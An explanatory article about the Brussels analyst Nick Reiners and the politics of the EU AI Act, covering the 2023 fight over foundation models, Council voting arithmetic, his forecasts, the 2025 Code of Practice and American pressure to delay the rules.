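# Nick Reiners on the politics of the EU AI Act

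## Who Nick Reiners is and what the AI Act does

Nick Reiners is a technology policy analyst in Brussels for Eurasia Group, a firm that advises companies and investors on political risk. He was previously a British diplomat to the European Union. Journalists have quoted him on the politics of the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation that sets requirements for artificial intelligence according to risk and applies in stages. When the European Parliament passed it in March 2024, GZERO Media (2024) described it as the first comprehensive AI law from a major government. Reiners's known comments on the Act come from the last weeks of 2023, when its adoption was still uncertain.

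Before Reiners became an analyst, he spent six years in the UK government, according to his profile at Eurasia Group. He was responsible for British policy on the free flow of data, meaning the rules on when data may cross borders, and was seconded to the European Commission. From 2018 to 2021 he was a diplomat at the UK Representation to the EU, which became the UK Mission after Brexit. He represented the UK in meetings of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate and vote on laws, and took part in its negotiations on the 2019 copyright reform. He later worked on the post-Brexit trade talks. He has master's degrees in physics from Bristol and in European politics and public policy from the College of Europe in Bruges.

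Reiners's copyright work is relevant to AI. Under the 2019 directive, rights holders can refuse to let software mine their works, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those refusals. But Reiners never negotiated the AI Act itself, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, more than a year after the UK gave up its seat in the Council. He does have experience of how the Council bargains, and he spent some time inside the Commission.

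Eurasia Group still listed Reiners on 31 March 2026, the latest date for which his post is confirmed. His profile lists his subjects as platform regulation, data flows, AI, competition and trade, but gives no job title. His most recent title on record is "senior geo-technology analyst", from February 2025.

Reporters have good reason to call Reiners, an analyst who has sat in Council meetings and, with no text to defend, can talk more freely than the negotiators. The final talks on an EU law take place in private, and the people taking part have reasons to keep quiet. For *Europe's world-leading artificial intelligence rules are facing a do-or-die moment*, an Associated Press story that quotes Reiners, Chan (2023) also sought out Dragos Tudorache, who was co-leading the Parliament's negotiators. Tudorache had promised at a public event to "keep you guessing until the very last moment", and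 his office told Chan he was unavailable.

### Forecasting for clients

Eurasia Group dates from 1998. Its self-description, copied at StratML, an archive of organisations' strategy statements, gives its purpose as helping investors and business decision-makers understand political risk. The firm's technology team covers artificial intelligence, supply chains and regulation around the world, and on its *Geotechnology* page the firm offers to help clients align their objectives with technology trends. Such clients pay for a judgement about what governments will do. A software company planning a European launch, for example, wants to know whether a rule will pass, when, and how strict it will be. It is usually not paying for an opinion on whether the rule is a good idea.

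In Chan's story, Iverna McGowan, of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that the models behind chatbots need regulation because otherwise nobody further down the chain is accountable. Kent Walker, Google's top legal officer, wanted the "best AI regulations, not the first". Both were saying what the law should be, while Reiners estimated the chance that it would miss its deadline. Events can prove a prediction from him that the Act would stall or survive wrong, but the prediction isn't evidence of what he thought of the Act, because a forecaster can dislike a bill and still think it likely to pass.

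Most of what a firm like Eurasia Group writes goes only to paying clients. A newspaper quotation is a small, simplified sample of that work, and outsiders can't check whether the private forecasts were better or worse. The firm also has interests beyond analysis. In a pitch to prospective clients, it offers to develop "a strategy on how to talk about the issues that matter" and to spread it using its analysts, its events team and its "built-in media company". Nothing connects Reiners's remarks on the AI Act to such work.

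Eurasia Group, Reiners's employer, owns GZERO Media, one of the outlets that quotes him. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* names his employer but doesn't mention that it owns the outlet. A privacy notice on the site lists GZERO Media among the firm's affiliates. Eurasia Group also has a link to the Code of Practice for AI models. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, joined the firm as a senior adviser in 2021 and was later one of the nine chairs and vice-chairs who oversaw the code's safety and security chapter, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

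### What he is on record as saying

The public record of Reiners's views on AI policy is small. Three appearances make up most of it, and they aren't equally good evidence.

The earliest is the GZERO Media article, which dates from late November 2023, judging by its contents. The writer doesn't quote Reiners directly, but paraphrases his views on how much power France, Germany and Italy had over the Act and when a deal was likely. The paraphrase wrongly places the decisive vote in the "Council of Europe", a separate human rights organisation in Strasbourg that has no part in making EU law. The mistake is probably the writer's, since Reiners had spent years representing his country in the Council of the EU and is unlikely to have confused the two. It is a reason not to rely on the exact wording of the rest of the paraphrase.

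Chan's story of 4 December 2023 is the best source, since it quotes Reiners directly and comes from a news agency that his employer doesn't own. The three quotes cover the chance that negotiators would not agree on the Act before the 2024 European elections, how much they still had to settle, and why the three largest EU economies had turned against part of the text.

The third is a radio interview from the AI summit in Paris. The web page for The World's *AI summit in Paris focuses on innovation, investment and de-regulation* (2025) has a short summary of the 10 February broadcast but no transcript. The programme's summary describes the EU and India as "playing 'catch-up'" with the United States and China while safety concerns "take a back seat". Reiners may well have agreed with that description, but the page shows only that he discussed the subject.

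### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, drafts a law and sends it to two bodies that can amend it. One is the directly elected European Parliament, which had 705 members in 2023. The other is the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states. A different country chairs the Council every six months and negotiates on its behalf; Spain did so in the second half of 2023. The Parliament and the Council each settle on their own version, and the law passes only if both then adopt the same text.

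The Parliament and the Council reconcile their two versions in a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which small teams from each go through the text with the Commission at the table. IAPP's *Luca Bertuzzi on the EU AI Act's political deal and what's next* calls the process "fairly opaque", and much of what outsiders knew about the AI Act talks came from a few persistent reporters. Progress can be hard to judge even with official figures. On 5 December 2023 the Spanish minister in charge, Carme Artigas, said that negotiators had agreed on about 85% of the technical wording, as The Christian Science Monitor's *EU leaders in a race against time* reported. The rest included the issues the two sides actually disagreed about, police use of facial recognition and the treatment of the models behind chatbots.

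A trilogue deal is provisional until the Parliament and the Council have both voted on it, so timing matters. Bareis (2023), writing the same day as Artigas's briefing, noted that the Parliament would soon dissolve for the June 2024 elections. It needed to vote by April, before its members left to campaign. Otherwise, the bill would have been left to new members and a new Commission, who might have wanted a different law. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, and the Parliament approved it the following March and the Council in May.

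### Four levels of risk

The Commission designed the AI Act as product safety law, like EU rules for toys, cars and cosmetics. Its main idea is that duties should depend on what a system is for. The same technology can sort spam or job applicants, and the Act treats these uses very differently.

The Act bans the practices in its top tier outright. One example is social scoring, where an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse as a result. The bottom tier covers uses with minimal risk, like spam filters and video games, and the Act adds almost no duties for these. In the tier just above, providers have some transparency duties. A chatbot's provider, for example, has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

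Most of the compliance work falls on the remaining level, high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is on a list in the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. Examples in CEPA's *The Washington Effect* include systems that "decide who is offered a job or a loan" or influence a diagnosis.

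Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must identify and reduce the risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. The system must then go through a conformity assessment, a formal check that all this has been done. Providers do the check themselves for most uses on the list, but for regulated products, the outside body that already certifies the product generally checks the AI too. Technical standards are supposed to spell out what "accurate" or "secure" means in practice, so a company preparing for the high-risk rules depends heavily on those standards arriving on time. The largest fines, up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, are for the banned practices; most other breaches carry a maximum of 3%.

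### Rules for the models themselves

This scheme had no obvious place for something like GPT-4, the model that powered ChatGPT in 2023. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and be built into many products, so its maker can't foresee every use. The 2021 draft barely mentioned such models. In the 2023 debate, people mostly called them foundation models. McGowan told Chan that regulating them "goes against the logic of the entire law", though she thought it necessary.

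The final Act deals with this by adding a second set of duties that apply to the model however it is later used. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, divide them into two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission's draft did not include this upper tier. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces it to the provisional agreement of December 2023.

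The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with 300 billion parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens would just cross the line. The threshold is a stand-in for capability, and the Act doesn't treat it as final: a provider can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable.

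The AI Act applies the term "systemic risk" to models and "high-risk" to AI systems, and one product can involve both. If a company builds a hiring tool on a very large model, the model's maker must meet the systemic-risk duties and the company selling the tool must meet the high-risk ones. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission supervises the models through its AI Office.

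The Act states the model duties in a few lines, and an instruction to "assess and mitigate" doesn't tell an engineer which tests to run. A code of practice is meant to supply that detail. The code for general-purpose models, published in July 2025 with contributions from companies, researchers and campaigners, is voluntary. A provider that signs and follows it can cite it as a way of showing compliance with the Act. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reported that the Commission would use the code as the benchmark. A company that refuses to sign breaks no law, but it must still meet every duty in the Act and show by other means that it does, possibly under closer scrutiny, as ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* noted.

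### The original timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but almost none of it applied that day. The December 2023 deal had already outlined the timetable. Bans would apply after six months, rules for AI models after one year and most of the rest after two, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act*. High-risk systems inside regulated products got three years.

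| Date | What was due to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for listed high-risk uses; the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products; deadline for models already on sale before August 2025 |

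The rules due on the first two dates took effect on schedule. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) confirmed that the model rules had begun to apply that August, though for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. The high-risk duties, which cost companies the most, were due last, after a new Parliament and a new Commission had taken office. Anyone who wanted those duties softened had two years to push for it, and in 2026 an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

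## The 2023 fight over foundation models

In November 2023, with about a month of negotiation left, the AI Act ran into trouble over the technology behind ChatGPT. The Parliament wanted binding duties for companies that develop foundation models, as most people then called general-purpose AI models. France, Germany and Italy wanted those companies to regulate themselves under codes of conduct. Reiners commented on the dispute twice before it was settled, so these comments are easier to test against the outcome than his other remarks on the Act.

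The Council had started adding rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, traced how the text changed under successive Council presidencies. Under Slovenia's presidency in 2021, the Act covered a general-purpose system only if someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act already covered. France, which took over in early 2022, added some duties for any such system that might be used for a high-risk purpose. The Czech presidency then proposed that these systems meet all the high-risk duties.

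The Parliament went further in June 2023, adding a new Article 28b with duties for developers of every foundation model, regardless of risk. By late October the negotiators seemed to have settled on a milder two-tier scheme, with light duties for all developers and stricter ones for those with the most powerful models. The Spanish presidency put this into a draft on 5 November. All developers would have had to document what their models could and couldn't do and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess their systemic risks and accept audits. Most of the companies in the upper tier would have been from outside Europe.

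Within days, at a Council working group meeting around 10 November, France, Germany and Italy came out against any rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early.

### The joint paper

On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated a joint position, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model. The governments gave examples of what to put in it, such as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations, studies of bias and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

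A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no penalties at first. A system of sanctions could follow if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and didn't correct the problem, but only after an observation period and an impact assessment. The governments also rejected the two-tier scheme outright. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that, in practice, the ChatGPT app would be covered, but GPT-4, the model underneath it, would not.

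Their main argument was that the AI Act regulates applications of AI, and that the risks lie in those applications "rather than in the technology itself". They also objected to writing "un-tested norms" into law. Aleph Alpha, a German developer of foundation models, argued similarly in a statement to Chan. It supported the Act's risk-based approach but considered it "not applicable" to foundation models, which it said needed "more flexible and dynamic" rules.

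This is a serious objection, and some supporters of model rules, including McGowan, accepted its premise. But a start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model can't inspect the training data or fix the model's faults. If the law regulates only the tool, the start-up has to answer for defects it didn't cause. The Parliament objected to leaving the whole burden on smaller players, according to Startupbusiness' *EU countries all agree on the text of the AI Act*. *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, from the Centre for Future Generations, likewise argued that duties on developers would make compliance simpler for smaller firms further down the chain. This argument was awkward for the three governments because they wanted to help European start-ups.

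Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, publicly rejected the joint paper. He wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, and that these were what the Parliament was asking for. The two sides were closer on documentation than the rhetoric suggested. They disagreed about whether the duties should be legally binding from the start and whether the most powerful models needed more of them.

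Events at OpenAI helped the Parliament's case. The company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before the joint paper circulated, and he returned within days. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the Act, told a conference that it was now clear such companies defend their businesses rather than the public interest. A group of computer scientists warned in an open letter that weakening the Act in this way would be "a historic failure".

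The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept the two tiers but weakened them, and it replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Developers would have to produce model cards, and models with systemic risk, identified at first by the computing power used in training, would face extra monitoring. The Commission would also draw up voluntary codes of practice. Kohn and van Neerven noted that the text did not mention penalties. Agence Europe's *AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that negotiators ended another technical meeting on 27 November without progress on the issue. They still aimed to finish on 6 December.

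### Could three countries block the Act?

Reiners's first comments appeared soon after the joint paper, in the article by GZERO Media, which his employer owns. He said that France, Germany and Italy could form a blocking minority if the Council voted. He thought their intervention made agreement by 6 December unlikely, but he saw strong political will on both sides to compromise before the European Parliament elections in June 2024.

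All of this is paraphrase, and the article is careless with details. Besides placing the vote in the "Council of Europe", the writer dated the Parliament's position to May 2023, a month early. The writer also said that a member of the Parliament, speaking to Politico, had called the joint paper a "declaration of war". Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) attributes the phrase to an anonymous parliament official speaking to Euractiv.

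As worded, the claim about the blocking minority is wrong by one country. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, a law like the AI Act passes the Council if at least 55% of member states, or 15 of the 27, vote in favour and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. Opponents can block it on population only if there are at least four of them and they represent more than 35% of the EU's population.

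The official population shares for 2023, in Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022), were 18.59% for Germany, 15.16% for France and 13.32% for Italy:

18.59 + 15.16 + 13.32 = 47.07%

The other 24 countries had about 237 million people, 54 million short of the 65% threshold, so the three had enough population to block the Act. They still needed a fourth state, but any other would have sufficed, even Malta, with 0.12% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against, so the fourth government didn't have to oppose the Act openly.

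| Governments against or abstaining | Share of EU population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (2023) | 47.07% | No, one state short |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta (2023) | 47.19% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria (2024) | 49.10% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria (2024) | 30.38% | No, short on both counts |

The four-state rule is meant to limit the ability of larger states to join together and stop proposals, as Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explained for the Parliament's research service. Reiners, a former Council negotiator, very likely knew the rule. He may have said that the three countries could form the core of a blocking minority, and the writer may have shortened this, or he may have used the shorthand himself. Even specialists use it. Before Brexit, Agence Europe's *After Brexit, Germany and France will have a blocking minority* reported that the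 two countries would need only one more, such as Italy or Spain.

The missing state makes little difference to his political point. The Council presidency had no reason to agree a text with the Parliament that the Council might not pass. On 21 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) already predicted that statutory rules on foundation models would not get a qualified majority. Large countries also have influence beyond their votes. The law firm Pinsent Masons accepted in *Why EU lawmakers won’t allow the AI Act to fall* that EU legislation can pass without France and Germany, but considered it implausible that other states would impose such economically important rules on them.

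### The odds before the final talks

In remarks the Associated Press published on 4 December, two days before the talks, Reiners said there was a "small chance but growing chance" that the Act would not be agreed before the elections. He said there was "simply so much to nail down" and that negotiators might have to scramble to finish in the new year even if they worked late into the night.

Others were gloomier. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, was closely involved in the negotiations. IAPP (2023) reported that in early November he gave the Act a 50-50 chance of being finished before the elections. More than 100 lines of text were still open, and after any deal, translators and lawyers would need time to prepare the final version for a vote. When the working group meeting broke down, his estimate fell to between 0 and 10%. By mid-November he was back at 50-50, according to IAPP's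 *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. On 27 November, Meyer rated the chances of the talks slipping into 2024 as "pretty high".

Reiners was therefore more optimistic than Zenner, a well-placed insider, about the most important deadline. But he spoke later, after the Commission had proposed its compromise, so the two estimates were based on different information.

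### How the forecasts turned out

The final talks began on Wednesday 6 December and ran through the night without a deal. Negotiators reached one shortly before midnight on Friday 8 December, after more than 37 hours of discussion, according to Agence Europe. Reiners was right that there would be no deal on 6 December, but it came only two days later, in the same round of talks.

His explanation was less accurate. He had linked the likely delay to the three countries' intervention on foundation models. But by early Thursday, negotiators had agreed on controls for generative AI, people familiar with the talks told Fortune (2023), and biometric surveillance was one of the main issues still open. The dispute over models wasn't what kept the negotiators there until Friday night, though it had used up weeks of preparation and may have contributed to the overrun.

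His remark about the new year is harder to judge, because Chan paraphrased it and "finish" could refer to either the political deal or the final text. Negotiators reached the deal in December, but on 11 December an EU official told Axios that technical details were still being worked out (*Industry groups wary of landmark EU AI Act*, 2023), and the Belgian presidency presented the final text only in January. Zenner had described this possibility in early November, with a deal on the main political points followed by weeks of hurried technical work. If Reiners meant the same thing, he was right. If he meant the deal itself, it came sooner than he feared, although he had said only that negotiators "might" need longer.

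The blocking minority also faced a real test in January. France was still trying to change the text, Germany and Italy had reservations, and Austria had joined them. PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* noted that the four could derail the legislation. They had enough votes to block it, with the required number of states and 49.10% of the population under the 2024 figures in Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023). They didn't need to share the same objection, and Austria's was about data protection.

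Germany then dropped out of the group opposing the deal. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing, ended his opposition in the last days of January, according to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*. That left France, Italy and Austria with 30.38% of the population and one state too few to block the deal. Italy gave way next, and France last. On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the deal. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March, six weeks before its last session ahead of the elections, and the Council adopted it on 21 May.

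The compromise Reiners expected before the elections did happen. But the Act's passage doesn't show that his later warning of a "small chance" of failure was wrong, since passage is compatible with any estimate short of certain failure. If the chance of failure was 10%, for example, the Act would still pass nine times out of ten.

One outcome can still favour one estimate over another. A common measure, the Brier score, takes the probability a forecaster gave to an event, subtracts it from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Lower is better. Reiners gave no number, but suppose "small" meant a 10% chance of failure, and so a 90% chance of success:

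Reiners: (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01
Zenner: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

Reiners does better, but someone who had called the Act certain to pass would have received a perfect score of zero, even though that forecast would have been overconfident in early December. Only a long series of forecasts could show whether the things Reiners calls unlikely happen about as rarely as he implies. His claim that the risk was "growing" is even harder to check, because nobody can observe whether it was rising on 4 December.

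### What each side got

The Parliament won on the main question. Developers of general-purpose models got binding rules instead of what Fox (2023), in *Base model regulation in the AI Act*, called a "mere voluntary commitment". The Act also kept the upper tier, which the three governments had opposed. The Parliament had wanted the Act itself to define the most powerful models, while the Council had wanted to leave this to the Commission. The final text combines the two approaches, setting the computing threshold in law and letting the Commission add other models.

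The three governments had some successes. The basic documentation duties look much like their model cards, and the voluntary Code of Practice resembles their codes of conduct. The upper tier was also narrow at first. RANE's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reported that only GPT-4 was then thought to fall into it. France considered the systemic-risk threshold too low and the duty to disclose training content too broad, but backed down on both points, according to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024). But the result was much closer to the two-tier scheme of October than to the joint paper.

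### Was the motive to resist American dominance?

Reiners told Chan that the three countries had changed their position because of "a determination not to let U.S. companies dominate the AI ecosystem" as they had cloud computing, e-commerce and social media.

The governments' own statements fit this well. In the joint paper, they asked for rules that encourage innovation "so that European players can emerge" in the global race. Wissing told Reuters, as quoted by DailyAI, that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to play in the "top AI league". In *EU countries reach agreement on AI*, Briganti (2024) used nearly the same terms as Reiners to describe the French position that Europe must not fall behind in AI as it had with the internet and social platforms.

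A more mundane explanation is that particular companies lobbied their governments. Mistral, a French start-up, and Aleph Alpha feared that strict rules would put them at a severe disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors, according to Kohn and van Neerven. Both were well connected. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who led its lobbying, had been President Macron's digital economy minister until 2022, and Aleph Alpha had funding from SAP and Bosch. Reiners doesn't mention this lobbying in the remarks quoted. The two explanations are compatible, since a government that wants a national champion will listen to the companies that could become one. But Reiners's account explains Italy's position better than lobbying does, because Italy didn't have a leading AI start-up to protect.

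It is weaker on the details of what the three governments proposed. They opposed the two-tier scheme, which would have put its heaviest duties mostly on American companies. Their own plan would have spared GPT-4 from statutory rules, and Apple and Google were among the companies that signed a letter backing it. Governments mainly concerned with holding back American firms would have had good reason to keep the two tiers. The Decoder reported that the three governments opposed them partly because they worried customers would trust smaller European providers less if a code of conduct bound only the big ones.

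## The Code of Practice, American pressure and the postponed deadlines

After the AI Act became law in 2024, the debate moved to how strict its rules would be in practice and when they would apply. Only two public appearances by Reiners from 2024 onwards have been found, a quote about data protection law and the radio interview from the Paris AI summit. No comments by him have been found on the Code of Practice, Vice President JD Vance, US tariffs, the campaign to "stop the clock" or the Digital Omnibus on AI, and his comments from 2023 don't show what he thought of any of them.

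GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, from late September 2024, covers a letter that Meta, Ericsson, Spotify and other companies had sent to EU leaders the week before about "inconsistent regulatory decision making" on AI. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, found the letter confusingly vague. Reiners suggested that the inconsistency came from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It "doesn't take a clear view on the legality of web scraping", he said, so national authorities had come to slightly different conclusions. Developers get much of their training data by scraping, which is the automated copying of web pages.

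Reiners was right that the authorities disagreed, though "slightly" understates how much. In guidance from May 2024, the Dutch authority treated scraping by companies as almost always illegal. The French authority was working on guidance that would allow it under conditions, on the ground that a developer can have a "legitimate interest" in the data. Reiners also pointed out that Meta had agreed, at the Irish regulator's request, to stop training on EU data. The Irish regulator oversees Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. Meta went ahead with the training in May 2025.

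This explanation of someone else's complaint concerned a different law from the AI Act and contained no forecast. The problem persisted, however. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, said in September 2025 that legal uncertainty over web data was slowing AI in Europe, and that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American ones, PYMNTS reported. Two months later the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI. That proposal was separate from the one to amend the AI Act.

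The Paris interview adds less. Reiners spoke to Marco Werman of The World from the summit floor on 10 February 2025, the day before Vance's speech there, so he can't have been reacting to it.

### Writing the Code

The AI Act required a code of practice for general-purpose models by 2 May 2025. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 outside experts to chair four working groups and write the text. The best known, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the work on safety with Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

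About 1,000 people attended the first plenary on 30 September 2024. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, 21% came from industry and 4% came from model providers, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The companies that would have to follow the Code therefore had roughly 40 people there, but they could also contribute in other ways, including separate workshops with the chairs.

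The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The chairs' opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a 30 March deadline for comments, which left participants less than three weeks. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, 69 days after the 2 May deadline and 23 days before the duties it explained began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board, in which member states are represented, approved the Code just before 2 August, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*.

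The final Code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form about its model and keeps it up to date. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* explains that regulators and the companies that build on these models need to understand them well. The copyright chapter includes a commitment not to get around paywalls when collecting data. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must write down in advance which levels of risk they would accept, test their models against those levels, and in most cases let independent evaluators test the models too.

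### Why companies could bargain over a voluntary text

A code that the largest developers ignore is of little use to a regulator. This gave the companies some power over the draft, because each could hint that it would stay out unless the text changed. But refusing also had a price, since a company outside the Code has to prove compliance in another way. Roughly, it should sign if

cost of following the Code < cost of proving compliance another way + cost of extra scrutiny

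Lobbying reduces the burden of signing the Code of Practice. The Commission also made signing more attractive. Its AI Office indicated that in the first year it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Act allowed the Commission to adopt its own binding common rules. The companies therefore had good reason to weaken the Code but not to block it. A threat not to sign was most credible from a single company that expected its rivals to sign.

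Meta and Google attacked the draft code in February 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it contained "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements", and Google's Kent Walker called it a "step in the wrong direction", as GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reported. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and objected to "members of civil society" leading the working groups. The companies argued on legal grounds that a document meant to explain the Act was adding duties the Act didn't contain.

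Lawmakers and campaigners thought the text was moving the other way. The March draft required providers to assess four systemic risks: help with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. It moved other risks, including large-scale discrimination, to an optional list. Several members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that narrowing the law this way was dangerous and undemocratic. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving "privileged access" to a few leading US companies as drafting came to an end.

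Both sides could be right, because a code can be more detailed than the law it explains and still be weaker than its own earlier drafts. The lawmakers got part of what they wanted on the disputed list. The final Code kept the four risks as a required minimum but also instructed providers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

More than two dozen companies had signed by the start of August 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the European start-ups that had lobbied against binding model rules in 2023. Google signed even though Walker said he still worried that the rules would slow AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it, and Kaplan said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

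If the Commission's main aim was to get the leading developers to sign, it largely succeeded. How much it gave up in return is harder to tell, because the drafts show what changed but not who caused each change. Nearly 1,000 participants sent comments, and many edits had more than one supporter.

### Pressure from Washington

Vance attacked European regulation in a speech in Paris on 11 February 2025, in front of the heads of government responsible for it. "We believe that excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry," he said. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, noted that Vance named the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, among the EU rules he objected to. *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* (2025), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, called the speech a rebuke to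 European efforts to curb AI's risks.

Later that month the White House issued a memorandum threatening tariffs over European digital taxes, fines and other measures it considered unfair to American companies. CEPA's *From AI to Digital Tax, Europe and US Clash on Tech* reported that the EU responded by "alternating" between threats of retaliation and hints that it might water down its digital rules. The memorandum mainly targeted digital taxes and the EU's laws on platforms and competition, and the AI Act was a side issue. But in April, about a week before the Code of Practice missed its deadline, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the Code.

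Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, blamed the Code's delay partly on criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. Caroli had worked on the Act for the Parliament's negotiators, so she knew the process well, but she was also defending a law she had helped write. The timing fits their explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that 13 part-time experts had only seven months to reconcile comments from hundreds of organisations.

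The AI Liability Directive is a better test of how far US pressure explains the Commission's actions. The Commission proposed the law in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. For example, a claimant who showed that a company had broken a relevant rule would not always have had to prove how that led the software to cause the damage. On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke, the Commission adopted its work programme for the year, in which it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

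Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that US pressure was the reason. She said the Commission was softening its rules to encourage innovation and investment in Europe, according to GZERO Media. The official reason in the work programme was "no foreseeable agreement" on the directive.

The speech itself can't have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission prepares its work programme over months. Broader American pressure could have, since the new administration's views were already known. But the directive had been stuck for more than two years and many governments had never wanted it, which is enough to explain why it was withdrawn. Virkkunen's denial is weak evidence either way, because a commissioner would be unlikely to admit dropping a law at a foreign government's request.

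American pressure became more explicit later in 2025. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries with digital rules he considered discriminatory. On 24 November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick visited Brussels and, according to the Atlantic Council, linked the removal of EU digital regulation to a possible deal on steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commission had already proposed delaying part of the Act five days earlier. *Don't abandon our values*, an IAPP opinion article, mentioned reports that Washington had asked Brussels to stop enforcing the AI Act, and argued that the EU should not make its laws "a negotiating chip in trade talks".

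### From "no pause" to a proposal

The idea of a delay also had European backers, and it reached the Council before the best-known company letter. In early summer 2025 the Polish government presented a paper on digital rules that suggested "stop the clock" legislation, according to Pinsent Masons. Such a law changes only the dates in an existing one. The EU had just used one to postpone its rules on companies' environmental and human rights reporting.

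On 3 July the chief executives of European companies including ASML, Philips and Mistral asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for high-risk systems and on those for general-purpose models, which were due to apply 30 days later. Caroli and Uuk counted 46 of them. The next day Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said there would be no "stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. Mistral signed the Code for general-purpose models within weeks of the letter.

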